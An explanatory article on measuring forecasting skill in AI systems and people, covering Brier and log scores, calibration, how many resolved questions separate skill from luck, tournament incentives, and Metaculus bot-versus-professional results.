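# Measuring forecasting and judgement skill in AI systems when outcomes are sparse or slow

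## How forecasts are scored, and what separates skill from luck

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June or a 3% chance of a great earthquake this year. Weather services have made such forecasts for generations, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make them about elections, prices and wars. Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that assesses how good they are. An evaluator sees only whether the event happened, not its true probability, so one outcome gives very little evidence on whether 70% was the right figure.

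Suppose four unrelated events each have a true 70% chance of happening. Ana forecasts 70% for all four, and Ben forecasts 90%. If all four happen, Ben gets the better score under any sensible scoring rule, because his forecasts were closer to "yes". The chance of this is 24% (0.7⁴), so an evaluator with only these four results would pick the wrong forecaster about one time in four. Real evaluators face a harder problem because they don't know the true probabilities.

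### Questions, resolutions and two scores

A forecasting question describes an event and a deadline precisely enough that someone can later rule "yes" or "no". That ruling is the question's resolution, and it is sometimes wrong. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point to repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and to error rates of 1–5% when an automated search tool makes the ruling.

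The most common score is the Brier score. Write q for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (q − y)², averaged over questions. Lower is better.

Ana gave a 70% chance to an event that happened, so she scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it hadn't happened, she would have scored 0.49. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the scores above. Some tournaments still use his version, so published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same form.

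The main alternative is the log score:

Log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect.

Ana's 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Ben's 90% forecast scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not.

The two scores differ sharply near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives a penalty of one point on the Brier score and an infinite penalty on the log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely bad log score. Whether such a heavy penalty is fair is partly a matter of taste. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard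 Selten, who found the value judgement behind the log score "unacceptable". But if the events that matter are rare, the difference between 1% and 0.01% may be the whole point of the forecast, and it barely changes the Brier score.

### Why an honest number should get the best score

Brier's worry in 1950 was that forecasters would end up "playing the system", putting down whatever the scoring formula favoured instead of what they thought about the weather. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. For the Brier score two lines are enough, as Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

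p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't control the first term. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so giving a probability above or below p worsens the expected score. Ben's 90% on a 70% event adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 per question. His expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, the same as if he had said 50% to everything.

Accuracy, the share of calls on the right side of 50%, gives no such protection. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, any forecast above 50% has an expected accuracy of 70%, so Ana's 70%, Ben's 90% and a forecast of 51% all tie. In the terms Dimitriadis and colleagues use, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that no dishonest forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but many do just as well. Counting correct calls also discards most of the information in each forecast, and Aldous calls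 it "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

Propriety is a statement about the expected score and nothing else. A forecaster who only cares about finishing first may still gain by exaggerating.

### Calibration, and why it is not skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Evaluators usually check this by sorting forecasts into bins of similar probability and comparing each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened.

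A forecaster can be better calibrated than another but less informative, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. One of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope, and a question set asks about each cardinal in turn. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because all the forecasts fall in one bin and one event in a hundred comes true. But the forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know who will be pope. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecast is more informative but worse calibrated, because 20% of the events in the 10% bin come true and none of those in the 0.5% bin do.

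The Brier and log scores both correctly rank the informed forecast above the flat one here. The informed forecast has a Brier score of about 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the flat one, and a log score of −0.032, against −0.056. If an outsider had won, though, the informed forecast's Brier score would have been about 0.0104, worse than the flat one's. The ranking could have reversed like this because the 100 questions had, in effect, one outcome.

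Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the same point with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 (lower is better). Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which sum to the full score. The calibration part measures the gap between each stated probability and how often it rained on the days given that probability. The refinement part measures how mixed wet and dry weather was on those days. The second forecaster gives wet and dry days the same probability, so all of the 0.25 is refinement. A third forecaster, who says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, is badly calibrated but separates the days perfectly, and scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who always says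 50%.

Calibration is also the easier part to achieve, and it is not evidence of knowledge. A 1998 theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra shows that a suitable randomised procedure can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of weather. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that calibration alone cannot separate expertise from uninformative procedures. Foster and Hart show that anyone can repair a miscalibrated forecaster from outside by replacing each stated number with the frequency that followed it in the past. No comparable method sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Hospitals and investors who act on a forecast still need calibration, so that the stated probability means what it seems to mean.

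### Skill needs a named reference

Whether a Brier score of 0.10 is good depends almost entirely on the questions. If a share b of the events happen, a forecaster who knows only that share and gives it as the forecast every time has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 when b is 50% and 0.0475 when b is 5%, so even a forecaster with little skill can score well when most of the events are unlikely.

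Mixed question sets cause a subtler problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and averages 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events beyond their base rate but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, but most people would prefer the first if the rare events were wars or pandemics.

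So skill, properly stated, is a forecaster's expected score advantage over a named reference on a defined population of questions. The reference might be a constant 50%, the base rate, another forecaster or a market. Meteorologists often express the advantage as a fraction. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give,

skill score = (forecaster's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score),

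which is 1 for perfection, 0 for a forecaster no better than the reference and negative for one who is worse. They add two warnings. Scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of situations, and the fraction is generally not a proper score even when the score inside it is.

How good a Brier score looks depends on the reference it is compared with. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models questions from Polymarket, with no search and no context beyond the question itself. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183. That is about 27% lower than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but only about 15% lower than the base rate's score of 0.216. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, which is better than 0.25 but worse than the base rate. The base rate is a slightly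 harsh reference here, because Li and colleagues computed it from the answers themselves. The other three Claude models also beat it, but their training cutoffs (the dates after which their training data should contain nothing) fall after the first of these questions resolved, so they may have seen some of the answers.

### Luck, written out

Luck is the part of an observed score that comes from how these particular questions happened to turn out. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, separates it from the rest with an identity. For one question, in the lower-is-better form used above,

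score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(y − p).

The first term is the uncertainty that even a forecaster who knew the true probability would face. The second is the penalty for getting that probability wrong, which reflects skill. The third is luck, which averages to zero and is the only term that contains the outcome.

When a 70% event happens, Ben's penalty is 0.04 and his luck term is −0.24, while Ana's penalty is zero and her luck term is −0.12. Ben's bolder forecast gives him twice as much good luck, and the extra 0.12 outweighs the 0.04 by which Ana is the better forecaster. A forecaster who always says 50% has a luck term of zero and scores 0.25 whatever happens.

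Nobody can compute this split for a real question, because nobody knows p. But an evaluator can give two forecasters the same questions and take the paired difference, which is the gap between their scores on each question. The p(1 − p) term is identical for both, so it cancels. As Aldous notes, this leaves, on average, the difference in their squared errors, so an evaluator can measure relative skill but not absolute skill. The luck terms cancel only partly, and the rest averages out only over many questions.

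The usual statistics try to convey how much luck remains in a result. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, over many valid uses, would contain the true value 95% of the time. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were truly no difference and every other assumption of the analysis held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this is not the probability that chance alone produced the result, although most people would like to read it that way. The other assumptions usually include that the questions are independent, and the conclave example shows how badly that can fail.

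### What a market price is

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 62 cents, the price is usually read as a 62% chance that the event will happen. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain 13 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 50% has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance. Below, "market price" also covers crowd forecasts used the same way.

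The market price is therefore a demanding reference, because it already reflects what informed people were willing to bet on, while the base rate requires no knowledge of the individual question. The price is also available before the event resolves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) even treats prices as the best available stand-in for the unknown true probabilities.

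Prediction-market prices are probably not always accurate estimates of probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and found that the probability a price corresponds to depends on the subject and the time left. Political prices were too close to 50%. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%. Weather prices in the last two days were too far from 50%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports prices matched real frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near the end.

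This makes it harder for an evaluator to judge skill by comparing a system with the market. In principle, a system could beat raw political prices by moving each one further from 50%, with no insight into politics. A system that only matches the market may have looked up the price. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, in which case the system may as well be shown that forecast.

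### Sparse outcomes and slow ones

Outcomes are sparse when few questions have resolved or the event being forecast rarely happens. The evaluator then has too few outcomes to average out luck. This problem is especially bad for rare events. Suppose a great earthquake has a 3% chance each year, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 1%. In the years without such an earthquake, on average 97 in 100, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.0009. The forecaster who understates the danger will therefore have the better overall score for most of a career. Adding questions helps only if they bring new outcomes; a hundred more questions about the same papal conclave would add almost nothing.

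Slow outcomes are a different problem from sparse ones. A thousand independent questions about 2050 are not sparse, but nobody can score them now. Paleka and colleagues point out that even ordinary live tests can take months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. The score may therefore come too late to correct the method that produced the model.

When outcomes are sparse, the evaluator needs more independent questions or a comparison that extracts more information from each one. When outcomes are slow, the evaluator needs something to score forecasts against before the answer is known, such as a market price, or a backtest on questions that have already resolved, though the system may have seen those answers. Some of the forecasts people most want from AI, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century, concern events that are both rare and decades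 away. Even waiting until the end of the century would not help much with these, because it would yield only one outcome.

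## Prediction tournaments won by chance: how many resolved questions are enough

The mathematics department at the University of York runs forecasting tournaments on the football World Cup and European Championship. Players give each match a probability of a win, a draw and a loss, and the player with the best average score wins. MacKay won the first tournament, in 2010, with quick, rough estimates, and later tried to work out what the win proved.

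MacKay's win in a 64-match prediction tournament was very weak evidence that MacKay was the best forecaster in it. The tournament used a three-outcome Brier score, on which lower is better and a player who gives every result a probability of one third scores 0.333. Using only the historical frequencies of wins, draws and losses would have scored 0.327. MacKay scored 0.298 and finished 0.002 ahead of the runner-up, the head of department, who submitted the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner of such a tournament is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead is more than 0.02, ten times MacKay's lead. In both of the tournaments that used this score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third.

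### How much luck a comparison contains

The rule of thumb comes from a short calculation about two forecasters who answer the same questions. It is simplest for yes-or-no questions. Call their stated probabilities a and b, and keep p for the true probability and y for the outcome (1 or 0). The paired difference on one question is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

Once both forecasts are in, only y can vary, and the formula multiplies it by 2(a − b). The standard deviation of y, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is √(p(1 − p)). So

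standard deviation of the paired difference = 2|a − b|√(p(1 − p)).

The square root is at most 0.5, reached when p is 50%, so the standard deviation is at most |a − b|. The evaluator can therefore bound the effect of luck without knowing the true probability. Averaging over N independent questions divides the standard deviation by √N. If δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N.

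If two forecasters typically differ by 0.1 on a question, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01. Luck alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations only about 5% of the time, so a gap above 0.02 would be fairly good evidence that one of them is better.

How often a better forecaster achieves such a gap depends on how much better it is. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other is always off by δ. The expected gap between them is δ², while the luck is proportional to δ. With δ = 0.1 and events near 50%, each question contributes 0.01 of skill and 0.1 of luck. The expected gap reaches two standard deviations when

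δ² = 2 × 2δ√(p(1 − p)) / √N, which gives N = 16p(1 − p)/δ².

| True probability | Wrong forecast | Questions needed | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 84 | 59 |
| 50% | 60% | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 576 | 58 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,600 | 800 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,584 | 16 |

The first row gives the case of Ana and Ben, where four questions were too few to tell them apart reliably. Halving the error requires four times as many questions, as the second and fourth rows show.

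These figures are minimums. At 400 questions, the expected lead in the second row is two standard deviations, so the actual lead falls short of that about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a two-standard-deviation lead needs about 800 questions. However, the worse forecaster rarely wins over 400 questions. MacKay puts the chance at about 2%, compared with about 16% over 100 questions.

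*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the same variance formula to AI agents that forecast against Polymarket prices. It assumes that an agent's forecasts typically differ from the price by 0.15 on events near 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the agent's edge in a one-sided test at the 5% level, an average edge of 0.02 requires 348 questions, an edge of 0.01 requires 1,392, and an edge of 0.005 requires 5,567.

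Even the 0.02 edge is hard to achieve. An agent that differs from the price by 0.15 and whose forecast always equals the true probability gains 0.15² = 0.0225 per question. If the true probability lies three quarters of the way from the price to the agent's forecast, the gain falls to about 0.011 and the agent needs roughly 1,100 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated three agents whose forecasts followed the true probabilities instead of the market price. After about 350 questions, all three were ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was statistically significant.

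### Rare events

The last row of the table is the worst case, because the 1,584 questions yield only about 16 events. If the 2% forecaster were right, there would be about 32. An evaluator with one such question a month would need 132 years to collect all 1,584 questions.

For this pair of forecasts, the log score needs more questions than the Brier score, about 2,000, despite its heavier penalties near zero. When each forecaster gives the same probability every time, the winner on either score depends only on how many of the events happen. The 1% forecaster wins on the Brier score if fewer than 1.5% of them happen, and on the log score if fewer than 1.44% do. The log score's threshold is slightly closer to the true 1%, so the observed rate is more likely to exceed it by chance. If the true probability were 2%, the log score would need fewer questions, about 2,500 compared with 3,100 for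 the Brier score.

The log score helps much more with gross errors. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.01% when the true probability is 1%, detecting the error takes about 640 questions with the log score and 1,600 with the Brier score, although these figures are rough because so few events happen. Neither score helps if no events happen, which is the case in 37% of 100-question tests at a true rate of 1%. The forecaster who gave 0.01% then beats one who gave 1% on both scores.

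Mixing rare and common events hides skill on the rare ones. In an example from Paleka and colleagues that combined coin flips with rare events, perfect foresight about the 50 rare events improved the overall average score by only 0.024. Scoring the rare events separately would reveal the skill, but the result would depend on the two or three that typically occur, and about 8% of the time none would occur.

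### When 100 questions are worth 27

All these calculations assume independent questions. Real question sets contain clusters, such as ten questions about one election or one central bank. Suppose 100 questions form ten clusters of ten, and the paired differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. Each question then shares some of its luck with nine others, which multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 questions are worth as much as 100/3.7, or about 27, independent ones. In general,

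effective number of questions = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation.

Adding more questions about the same events barely helps. With 100 questions in each of the ten clusters, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and adding more on those ten events would never raise that number above 34. An evaluator who needs the equivalent of 400 independent questions would need 1,480 if they came in clusters of ten questions each.

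The correlation in the formula is between paired differences, and it can differ from the correlation between outcomes. If one forecaster is more optimistic than the other on every question about a ceasefire, a single surprise moves all those differences the same way, but some of the shared luck cancels when each forecaster is the more optimistic one on some of the questions. A cautious evaluator can average the paired differences within each cluster and treat each average as one observation.

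### Why the top of a large field is overrated

A tournament winner's skill is harder to judge than that of either of two forecasters picked in advance, because the winner is picked for having the best score, which partly reflects luck. Among 300 equally skilled forecasters with independent luck, the best score will typically be almost three standard deviations better than the average. The top score therefore tends to overstate the winner's skill, an effect known as the winner's curse.

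Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 0.3. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. Someone who knew every true probability beat someone who was off by 0.1 in 87% of simulations. But the most accurate contestant never won the whole tournament, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

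The best forecasters in this model give almost identical probabilities and get almost identical scores, so they effectively count as one contestant. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and some happen to err towards the actual outcomes. Aldous gives the example of 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an average total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a field of 300 with a range of errors, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23.

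This extreme result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous gave every contestant an error of at least 0.1, better contestants were more likely to win, though the very best still won less often than one might guess. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Shared errors make the field behave like one with fewer contestants, and people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Language models trained on much the same text probably do too.

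AI systems now place near the top of forecasting tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting site Metaculus. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup, which was still under way. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. Five places in the top ten are harder to attribute to luck than a single win, but how much harder depends on how many agents entered and how similar their forecasts were.

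Outside a tournament, nobody knows how many competitors there are. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. An evaluator would want to know how many similar systems lost their stake in order to judge how much of that gain was luck.

### Gambling to finish first

Contestants can also deliberately increase the role of luck. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster may accept a worse expected score to get a wider spread of possible scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that forecasters can often improve their chance of the top score by reporting more extreme beliefs.

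Some of the York players did something like this after the department switched to log scores. They put 100% on an outcome near the end of a tournament and finished with a score of minus infinity. A leader has the opposite incentive. In 2010 MacKay protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities for the last few games, and then noticed that they were nearly identical to the bookmakers'.

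Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to measure how much contestants gain by making forecasts more extreme than they believe. One simulated tournament had ten yes-or-no questions and 35 contestants. Ten contestants were skilled and honest, and five were equally skilled but changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. If the true probability is 50%, this change worsens the expected Brier score for that question from 0.25 to 0.5, but half the time it produces a perfect score of 0. Over 10,000 runs, these five were the most likely to finish in the top five. The honest skilled forecasters were the least likely, behind even a group of unskilled forecasters who sometimes got lucky.

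A perfect forecaster can also gain from misstating its forecasts. In a tournament of five questions about numerical quantities, against 30 opponents, Sempere and Lawsen's perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% when it misstated the spread of two forecasts. Distorting a single forecast helped much less after about ten questions. Even with 30 questions and 100 contestants, however, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for contestants whose forecasts were slightly off-centre.

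Sempere and Lawsen also found a platform whose score rewarded exaggeration even without a prize. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that recruits superforecasters from its top 2%, weighted the Brier score by the share of a question's life for which the forecaster had a forecast in place. If the question resolved early, its life ended there. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecast covering only those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but for only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. Measuring the weight against the question's full planned life removes the problem. The company told Sempere and Lawsen it already knew of the flaw and that the superforecasters' own platform used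 a proper rule.

A system can take a larger gamble when questions are correlated, and a longer list of such questions makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that must forecast the politics and economics of 2025 from September 2024. An honest system averages its forecasts over the two possible winners of the US presidential election. A system that treats one result as certain will be badly wrong about half the time, but otherwise it will look brilliant on dozens of questions at once.

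In their toy version, a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips favours heads or tails by two to one. Before any flips, the honest forecast for each one is 50% heads, which earns a log score of −0.69 per flip (higher is better). One gambler always forecasts 67% heads and another always forecasts 33%. The gambler who matches the hidden coin scores about −0.64 per flip, and the other scores about −0.87. Their average is about −0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's score, but in a long enough series one of them almost always finishes first.

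Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models use such strategies, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another. Even if no model uses them, when a benchmark includes enough models with different political leanings, the one whose leaning matched the election result will tend to rank at the top.

### Testing the remedies

The easiest way to reduce the number of questions needed is paired comparison, in which forecasters answer the same questions. For events with a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who says 80% should outscore one who says 70%. If both answer the same questions, the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard deviations after 256 questions. If each answers a different set, it takes about 3,300 questions each, because they no longer share the same luck. Sets of unequal difficulty would raise that number further.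 Even so, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the calculators commonly used to plan sample sizes focus on unpaired comparisons.

A shared question list also stops contestants from choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even when it knows that probability exactly, because answering would worsen its expected average. Pairing does not correct for correlated questions or the number of contestants.

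Testing over several separate periods deals with both problems but takes longer. Paleka and colleagues recommend periods with different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that any one election affects only one period. A system that bets everything on one coin-flip event per period has a 3% chance of being right five times running, so among 32 such systems, one on average will succeed. The evaluator should therefore pick the winner on some periods and measure its skill on others, where its earlier luck doesn't count. Superforecasters passed a test of this kind. In a 2015 study that Aldous quotes, researchers selected each year's top performers, who then stayed highly accurate for two years across hundreds of questions.

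Readers can judge from an interval how much of a result may be due to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led a team of bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so the lead is no evidence that the professionals were better. Calibration figures need intervals too. In simulations from *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013), the calibration part of the Brier score had a true value of 0.034, and estimates of it from 250 forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.012.

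An ordinary interval that ignores clusters like the ones above, with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, will be only about half as wide as it should be. Ordinary intervals also don't correct for choosing the winner after seeing the scores, and an evaluator who tests hundreds of systems at once needs a stricter threshold for each.

Shrinking scores towards the mean corrects the winner's curse directly. The evaluator keeps only part of each forecaster's lead over the field's average:

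share kept = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

Suppose skill varies across the field with a standard deviation of 0.01 in average Brier score, and luck over 100 questions has the same standard deviation. The best estimate of the winner's true lead is then half the observed lead. With 400 questions, the standard deviation due to luck halves, and the best estimate rises to 80% of the observed lead. The spread of skill is uncertain, but evaluators can estimate it by comparing the same forecasters' scores in two separate periods.

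If luck has the same variance for every forecaster, shrinking scores toward the mean doesn't change the ranking, so a forecaster who won by luck still ranks first, with a lower score. Gamblers' scores contain more luck, so shrinking each forecaster's score according to its own variance pulls theirs down further. However, this doesn't account for a bet on an event that affects several questions unless the evaluator has grouped those questions into one cluster.

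None of these corrections removes the incentive to gamble, because it comes from the prize. MacKay suggests collecting all forecasts in advance, so that nobody can react to the standings. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* offers two contest designs in which honest forecasting is the best strategy with a single prize. The second design picks the best forecaster with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows. However, it guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if news about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about another, which rules out the election case. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. They also warn that the prestige of finishing first can outweigh the prize money, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise. An AI company that enters several contests and advertises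 its best result has the same incentive to gamble, whatever the organisers pay.

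## Metaculus FutureEval: AI bots against professional forecasters

FutureEval is a series of live tournaments in which the forecasting site Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten of its best human forecasters, the Pros. In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros beat a team of top bots by 20 points per question. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and neither lead was statistically significant. The bots have clearly improved, but about 100 shared questions a season are too few to show that they now forecast as well as the Pros.

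### How a season works

All the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no bot can have seen the answers in its training data. In spring 2026 Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus itself ran more than 60 of the 173 bots, giving them much the same prompt but different language models. It annulled 30 questions and scored the other 297.

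Metaculus picked about a third of the questions, largely at random, for the Pros to answer. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that window, so neither side had much fresher news. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots because a bot that copied them would have looked as skilled as the Pros. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they worked as a team, whereas Metaculus combined the bots' forecasts only afterwards.

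Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten, so luck in qualifying did not carry over into the comparison. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. For a question with several options, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, it averages the members' probability distributions.

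Metaculus also gives lower weights to some bot-only questions that are likely to resolve together, so that one event doesn't decide which bots make the team. The weights made little difference in spring 2026. Without them, the top ten bots would have been the same, with eighth and tenth place swapped.

The rules have changed over time. In the first season, questions stayed open for 24 hours and only a bot's final forecast counted, according to Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024). Metaculus also let the size of the bot team vary in 2024, with nine bots in the third quarter and one in the fourth.

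### Head-to-head and peer scores

The head-to-head score compares two forecasters on one question. It is the difference between their log scores, multiplied by 100:

if the event happens, 100 · ln(bot probability / Pro probability);
if it does not, 100 · ln((1 − bot probability) / (1 − Pro probability)).

A positive score means the bots did better. One question in late 2024 asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros' median forecast was 72%. The bot "team", which that season was a single bot called pgodzinai, forecast 3%, apparently because it valued Nvidia at $1.2 trillion instead of the correct $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored 100 · ln(0.97/0.28) = 124. If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have scored 100 · ln(0.03/0.72) = −318. Metaculus uses this question to show how a forecaster with a worse analysis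 can get lucky. At full weight, this one result added 1.3 points to the season's average, about as much as the gap between bots and Pros in spring 2026.

The peer score extends the comparison to a whole field by averaging a forecaster's head-to-head scores against every other participant on a question. Suppose three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens. Their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55, which add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, but the peer scores still add up to zero, so they adjust for difficulty. They also depend on who else enters, so the peer score of a bot that never changes will fall as better bots join.

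An average head-to-head score is easier to interpret as the size of forecasting error that would produce it. Suppose each event in a series has a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, while an opponent guesses too high or too low at random. An opponent who says 42% or 58% loses by about 1.3 points per question, close to the spring 2026 gap. One who says 30% or 70% loses by about 9, and one who says 21% or 79% loses by about 20.

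### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bots in team | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
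| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

The first five comparisons each used 93 to 113 shared questions. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The table shows twice that value to make it comparable with the others. The summer interval is calculated from the average and p-value that Wilson reports.

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* found the Pros significantly better than the bots on 113 questions in the first season. In the next season the gap shrank from 11.3 points to 8.9 and was no longer significant, and Metaculus announced that bots were "closing the gap". Two readers objected, one of them pointing out that a study with a single question could also have found no significant difference. Metaculus conceded that the announcement's title was "a bit dramatic". Over the next two seasons the gap grew to 17.7 points and then 20.03.

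Part of that growth came from new kinds of question. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice ones in early 2025. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports an average score of −37.5 for the bot team on the multiple-choice questions. On yes-or-no questions alone, the scores for the first five seasons were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8, −14.8 and −2.5.

The gap also depends on how good the Pros are. Metaculus ran a simple bot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in all four of the early seasons with only minor changes. Its rank fell from 4th of 55 bots to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and then 82nd of 96, which suggests that the other bots were improving even though the gap to the Pros was not closing. Metaculus suggests that the Pros were improving too, mostly by learning to work together and perhaps partly by using AI tools for research.

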